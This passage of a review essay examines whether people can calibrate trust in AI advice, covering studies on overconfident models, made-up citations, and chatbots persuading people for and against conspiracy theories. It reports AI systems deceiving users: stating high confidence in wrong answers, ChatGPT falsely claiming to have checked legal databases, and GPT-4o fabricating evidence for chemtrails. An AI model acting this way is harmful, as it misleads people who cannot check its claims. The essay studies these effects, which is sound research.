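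Siding with the AI may also be the right choice. In October 2026 Microsoft reported in *Science* that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. Someone who always sided with the physicians on those cases would get 47 fewer correct diagnoses per hundred than someone who always sided with the system. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the physicians 47%.

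Several findings suggest that people do make this kind of mistake. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overrated their own competence took too little advice from an AI. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, the participants were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI was performing as usual, they would have done far better by copying it. The surer they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's answer, much as people give too little weight to human advice.

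These results don't justify trusting AI in general. MAI-DxO is one system working through simulated cases, and a patient is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged that 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions were unsafe. Because these systems differ in reliability, a patient who trusted them all equally would misjudge most of them.

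### Can people learn from an AI's mistakes?

People learn from experience which mechanics to believe, and they might learn which chatbots to believe in the same way. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students in California. The students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

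| Student's view before the fifth conversation | Told the correct answers along the way? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When nobody told the students the correct answers, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably lower their trust in the AI, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Trust started high and fell only when students learned of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build up as the AI proved reliable. The instructions had told every student that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. This warning plainly wasn't enough, though it may have had some effect, since there was no group without it for comparison.

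Feedback helped a lot, but students who were unsure still sided with the AI 61% of the time after watching it get everything wrong. They rated an honest mistake and a deliberate attempt to mislead as about equally likely explanations for its errors, although the researchers had told the AI to mislead them.

Some of the learning may have been quite simple. Another group of students got one-line hints from the AI with no argument. With feedback, they followed the last hint 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if the earlier hints had been wrong. Like the three-year-olds with the paper marker, they may just have learned whether the hint pointed to the right answer.

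In a final experiment, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who may well have argued less skilfully, so the difference doesn't show that people trust an adviser more because it is an AI.

### Correcting for overconfidence

People can also learn to adjust for a source that is always overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, a simulated AI named the most common colour and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were then immediately told whether it was. The colours were equally common, so participants could base their judgements only on the stated confidence.

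Some participants had an overconfident AI that was right half the time when it stated about 75% confidence. They judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. People with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)).

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much attention they pay to its confidence. At the start *b* averaged about 0.6, so people treated a stated confidence of 50% as if it were 65%. After each round, *b* and *w* shift in proportion to how surprising the result was, so someone with an overconfident AI ends up with a lower *b*.

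Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that version, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time late in the experiment. By then their *w* was close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to treat high confidence as a sign of error.

Ordinary users have a harder task than these participants, who got feedback every few seconds. A person who asks a chatbot about a career move may wait years for the result and then not know whether the advice caused it. The simulated confidence was also so informative that a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors.

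### Saying "I'm not sure"

If models put their confidence into words, people might need less feedback. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people put more trust in the explanations that sounded surer. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

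But their own answers did not improve. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing the correct one. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, however, 404 participants followed fewer of a fictional AI search engine's wrong answers to medical questions, and were more accurate overall, when it hedged in the first person. Doubt is also more useful outside an experiment, where a buyer who learns that an answer is doubtful can take the car to a mechanic.

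Expressions of uncertainty help only if models use them more when they are wrong, and often they don't. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models from six developers stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. None declined to answer, though the test gave no credit for declining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from the user, whether or not it was correct.

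Models also differ a lot in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether several models could tell who wrote stories, papers and online comments, and asked how sure they were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43% confident on average and right 5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models were right more often than they predicted. A user who has learned what "fairly sure" means from one model may have to learn it again after switching to another.

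### Explanations, citations and prompts to check

Explaining an AI's answer can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were correct 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose. However, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites work in which explanations helped by making clear where the model's reasoning differed from the person's.

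Citations seem more promising because checking them can protect readers, but they can mislead anyone who doesn't look them up. A made-up reference looks just like a real one, as Kubsch points out, and in one check a leading model without access to the literature invented 44.5% of the references in the research proposals it drafted. Yifan Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

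Asking a chatbot whether its claims are true is no substitute for checking them independently. Magnus recalls two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not search.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021, including one in which people had to make their own decision first. These designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to adopt them. Kubsch adds that the protection ends when people switch to a different system, and would rather teach them a habit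 of checking that they can use with any system. Nobody has yet shown that such a habit protects people from an AI that is confidently wrong.

Kubsch also doubts that people can rely on a second AI to check the first, since somebody would have to assess its answer too. That is a little too strong, because agreement between two systems can be evidence that they are right. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will be right almost 99% of the time when they agree (0.81 ÷ 0.82). If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 90%. Models trained on similar text probably fall in between, so the buyer would learn more from a mechanic who drives the car than from a second AI, because the mechanic's mistakes have different causes.

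## Do people's checks on content work when an AI argues?

Suppose the chatbot tells the car buyer that the whine in second gear comes from a worn gear rather than a worn bearing, because the bearings turn in every gear and she hears the noise in only one. She can assess this argument without knowing anything about the chatbot. If the bearings turn in every gear, a bad one should whine in all of them. The reasoning is as good from a chatbot as from a mechanic, so content checks ought to work better on AI speakers than source checks, which rely on cues that a chatbot gives whether or not it is right.

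But she has only the chatbot's word that the bearings turn in every gear. She can see whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but she can't tell whether the premises are true unless she already knows something about the subject or looks them up, and a chatbot can give her a dozen premises in a few seconds.

Making many claims ought to be risky for a speaker who invents some of them. If a buyer can recognise one in five false claims about gearboxes, she has about a 49% chance of spotting at least one of three false claims, and a 93% chance of spotting at least one of twelve. If she knows nothing about gearboxes, though, each added claim looks like more evidence, and the speaker risks nothing by making it.

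Many experiments have measured how much an AI can change people's minds. Vigilance works if people change their minds in response to true evidence but not false evidence, so the most informative experiments have the AI sometimes argue for the wrong side.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. Belief had not detectably recovered two months later. Even among people who called the theory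 extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points.

These figures come from the original article, for which *Science* issued an expression of concern in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected record in September, which covers 2,044 people and still puts the reduction at about 20%, lasting two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

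People seem to have responded to the evidence more than to the speaker. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people and found that the facts mattered most. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 955 people that the arguments also worked on those who thought a human was making them. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) concludes that chatbots persuade people despite being recognisable as AI.

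Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In their paper, *Dialogues on Democracy*, arguments tailored to each person's claim reduced confidence in that claim more than simply stating that it was wrong. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that dialogues with another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also reduced belief in those theories.

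An AI has fewer facts to argue with soon after an event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Dialogues with the AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts. In the Trump experiment, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

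The follow-ups gave mixed results. Two months after the Trump dialogues, participants were less inclined to think that someone would hide the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life. The Kirk dialogues had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting that happened soon afterwards, though participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

The 2024 dialogues also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, again by about 3 points. Such spillovers are harder to count as successes. The drop may be reasonable if people realised their usual sources were unreliable, but they hadn't heard any evidence about those theories. They may just have become less suspicious, which would be a mistake when a conspiracy is real.

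### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The conversations raised people's agreement with the model's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

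The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than a point. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

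Hackenburg and colleagues also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

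These versions were still the most persuasive, which they might not have been if listeners had noticed the inaccuracies. But the inaccuracies may not have made them more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

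People also argue by presenting many facts, so an AI might have no special advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional fundraisers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for their research, and could win up to £1,000.

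| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

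The researchers tested vigilance unusually directly in these conversations by asking listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also linked about as closely as accurate ones to persuasion and to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. This applied to claims by humans as well as AI, but an AI can make more of them before the listener has had time to think about the first.

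Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In the experiment closest to a field test, people talked to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had once raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The result shows that AI can move people to act, but it is weak evidence about whether people can resist a bad argument, because a donation, unlike a belief, can't be false.

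### When the AI argues for something false

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person an AI that argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

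| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

With the first two versions, the AI was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. People responded strongly to what they heard, but someone equally likely to hear either side would end up, on average, hardly any closer to the truth. This is much like the used-car game once every dealer with a bad car says "good".

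The experiment was a hard test for content checks because everyone discussed a theory they were already unsure about, so few of them can have known enough to check the AI's claims. In one conversation about chemtrails, the supposed chemicals in the trails that aircraft leave, a participant's confidence rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o made up supporting evidence.

Some results still suggested that truth had an advantage. With the safeguards removed, arguments against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, so the false beliefs weren't hard to reverse. But the second AI also told people that the first had misled them, so they may have been no better at checking the second AI than the first.

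The instruction to use only accurate claims helped in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory at all, and when it did, it was less convincing than the standard version. But it still raised belief in theories that were mostly false by choosing true facts that gave a misleading impression, as the dealer does when he says the car "passed its inspection in March".

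In the last experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four newer models. When the researchers told the models to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14 points. People's final beliefs therefore depended much more on which model they got than on how well they checked what it said.

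### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An AI that offers to check facts can mislead people in much the same way. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each one true or false, correctly or incorrectly, and participants could change their rating. Half of the participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a much older model.

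Wrong verdicts on headlines misled people more when they came with explanations, which raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

That comparison probably exaggerates how convincing the deceptive explanations were. Someone who has correctly rated a true headline at 4 can raise the rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by 3 after a deceptive one. The study's materials also needed more checking. One trivia example marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The main results come from the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them directly.

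People's checks on content partly worked. Deceptive explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines when the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict on the headline wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. People could apparently notice that a reason didn't support its conclusion, which they can do without knowing the subject. They had no similar protection when the logic was sound but the facts were wrong.

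### Does knowledge protect people?

Kubsch argues that people can catch a false claim without already knowing the answer, as long as they know something that conflicts with the claim and use that knowledge. Kubsch also distinguishes between people's ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones and their readiness to trust any claim. More knowledge should improve that ability, whereas a general warning about AI may change only how readily people trust.

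The evidence that knowledge protects people is encouraging but limited. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who were confident and correct resisted the AI better than unsure ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is small, and the AI's lead over human persuaders doesn't measure how well knowledge protects people from false claims.

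People's confidence in their own knowledge may not protect them. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their knowledge of a headline more highly were more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking gave no detectable protection either.

Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, measured how readily 99 Polish university students admitted that their views about health might be wrong. Each student then read one of three dialogues, all written by GPT-4, in which an AI gave advice about exercise and mental health. One dialogue was accurate, one said that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one claimed that muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

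| Dialogue | Average credibility (1 to 7) | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −0.39 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −0.46 |

The students found the accurate dialogue much more credible than the other two, so their content checks worked fairly well. Humbler students were more doubtful of the pseudoscience but not of the accurate advice. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility makes people doubt selectively rather than doubt everything.

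That conclusion is premature because only 33 students read each dialogue. A rough test suggests that even the gap between the largest and smallest correlations could be due to chance, though only just. The students also rated their own humility, and they read a short dialogue instead of arguing with an AI that could answer their objections. The study did not detect a difference in their willingness to share the pseudoscientific dialogues and the accurate one.

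Still, these results fit the findings on self-rated knowledge. People who think they know a subject may see no need to check a claim about it, while those who suspect they might be wrong have a reason to. Neither study measured what participants actually knew, so it would be useful to add a test of health or political knowledge.

People can also make up for missing knowledge by looking things up. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted chatbots more when they were more conversational, even when their information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify the information made them more sceptical, which is an improvement only if they mainly doubt the wrong answers.

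### Are people still hard to fool?

Mercier's view that people are hard to fool holds up better against this evidence than one might expect. Much of his case concerns mass persuasion, such as the American election campaigns whose average effect on votes was about zero. The 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people included no human persuaders, although Maynard contrasts it with this record and describes it as showing that AI messages persuade better than human ones. The comparison with humans came a year later.

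In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written. But the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so conversation can't be the whole reason AI seems to succeed where campaigns fail. Participants in these studies were paid to read political arguments and gave their opinions minutes later, whereas voters can ignore a leaflet, and they hear from the other side before they vote. The 1.9-point effect that remained after several months is much easier to reconcile with Mercier's evidence.

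The 2024 experiments also support his claim that good arguments can change people's minds. They are stronger evidence against the view that conspiracy theorists are immune to evidence than against his view.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically reliable. These people had come to believe the theory more, but were not much more willing to support it publicly. The posts were hypothetical, but the result fits both Mercier's idea that people hold some beliefs shallowly and the earlier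 evidence that people expect to lose trust if they share false stories.

Mercier's view is harder to defend when an AI supplies facts that people can't check. Nobody can be expected to recognise a false claim about a subject they don't know, but on his account they should then accept it only if they have reason to trust whoever made it. Many of these participants accepted such a claim from an AI with no record of being right and no reputation to lose. Those who already trusted AI more moved further towards both true and false conclusions.

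This also weakens the case for expecting content checks to work better than source checks. Listeners can inspect an argument whoever makes it, but a premise they can't check is testimony, so whether to believe it depends on the source. The buyer can follow every step of the chatbot's reasoning about her gearbox and still depend on a claim about the bearings that she can't check.

None of these experiments gave people much reason to be careful, since even the donors were only deciding what to do with £1. Mercier expects people to be warier when mistakes are expensive. An experiment could test this by having an AI argue for good and bad purchases that participants would make with their own money.
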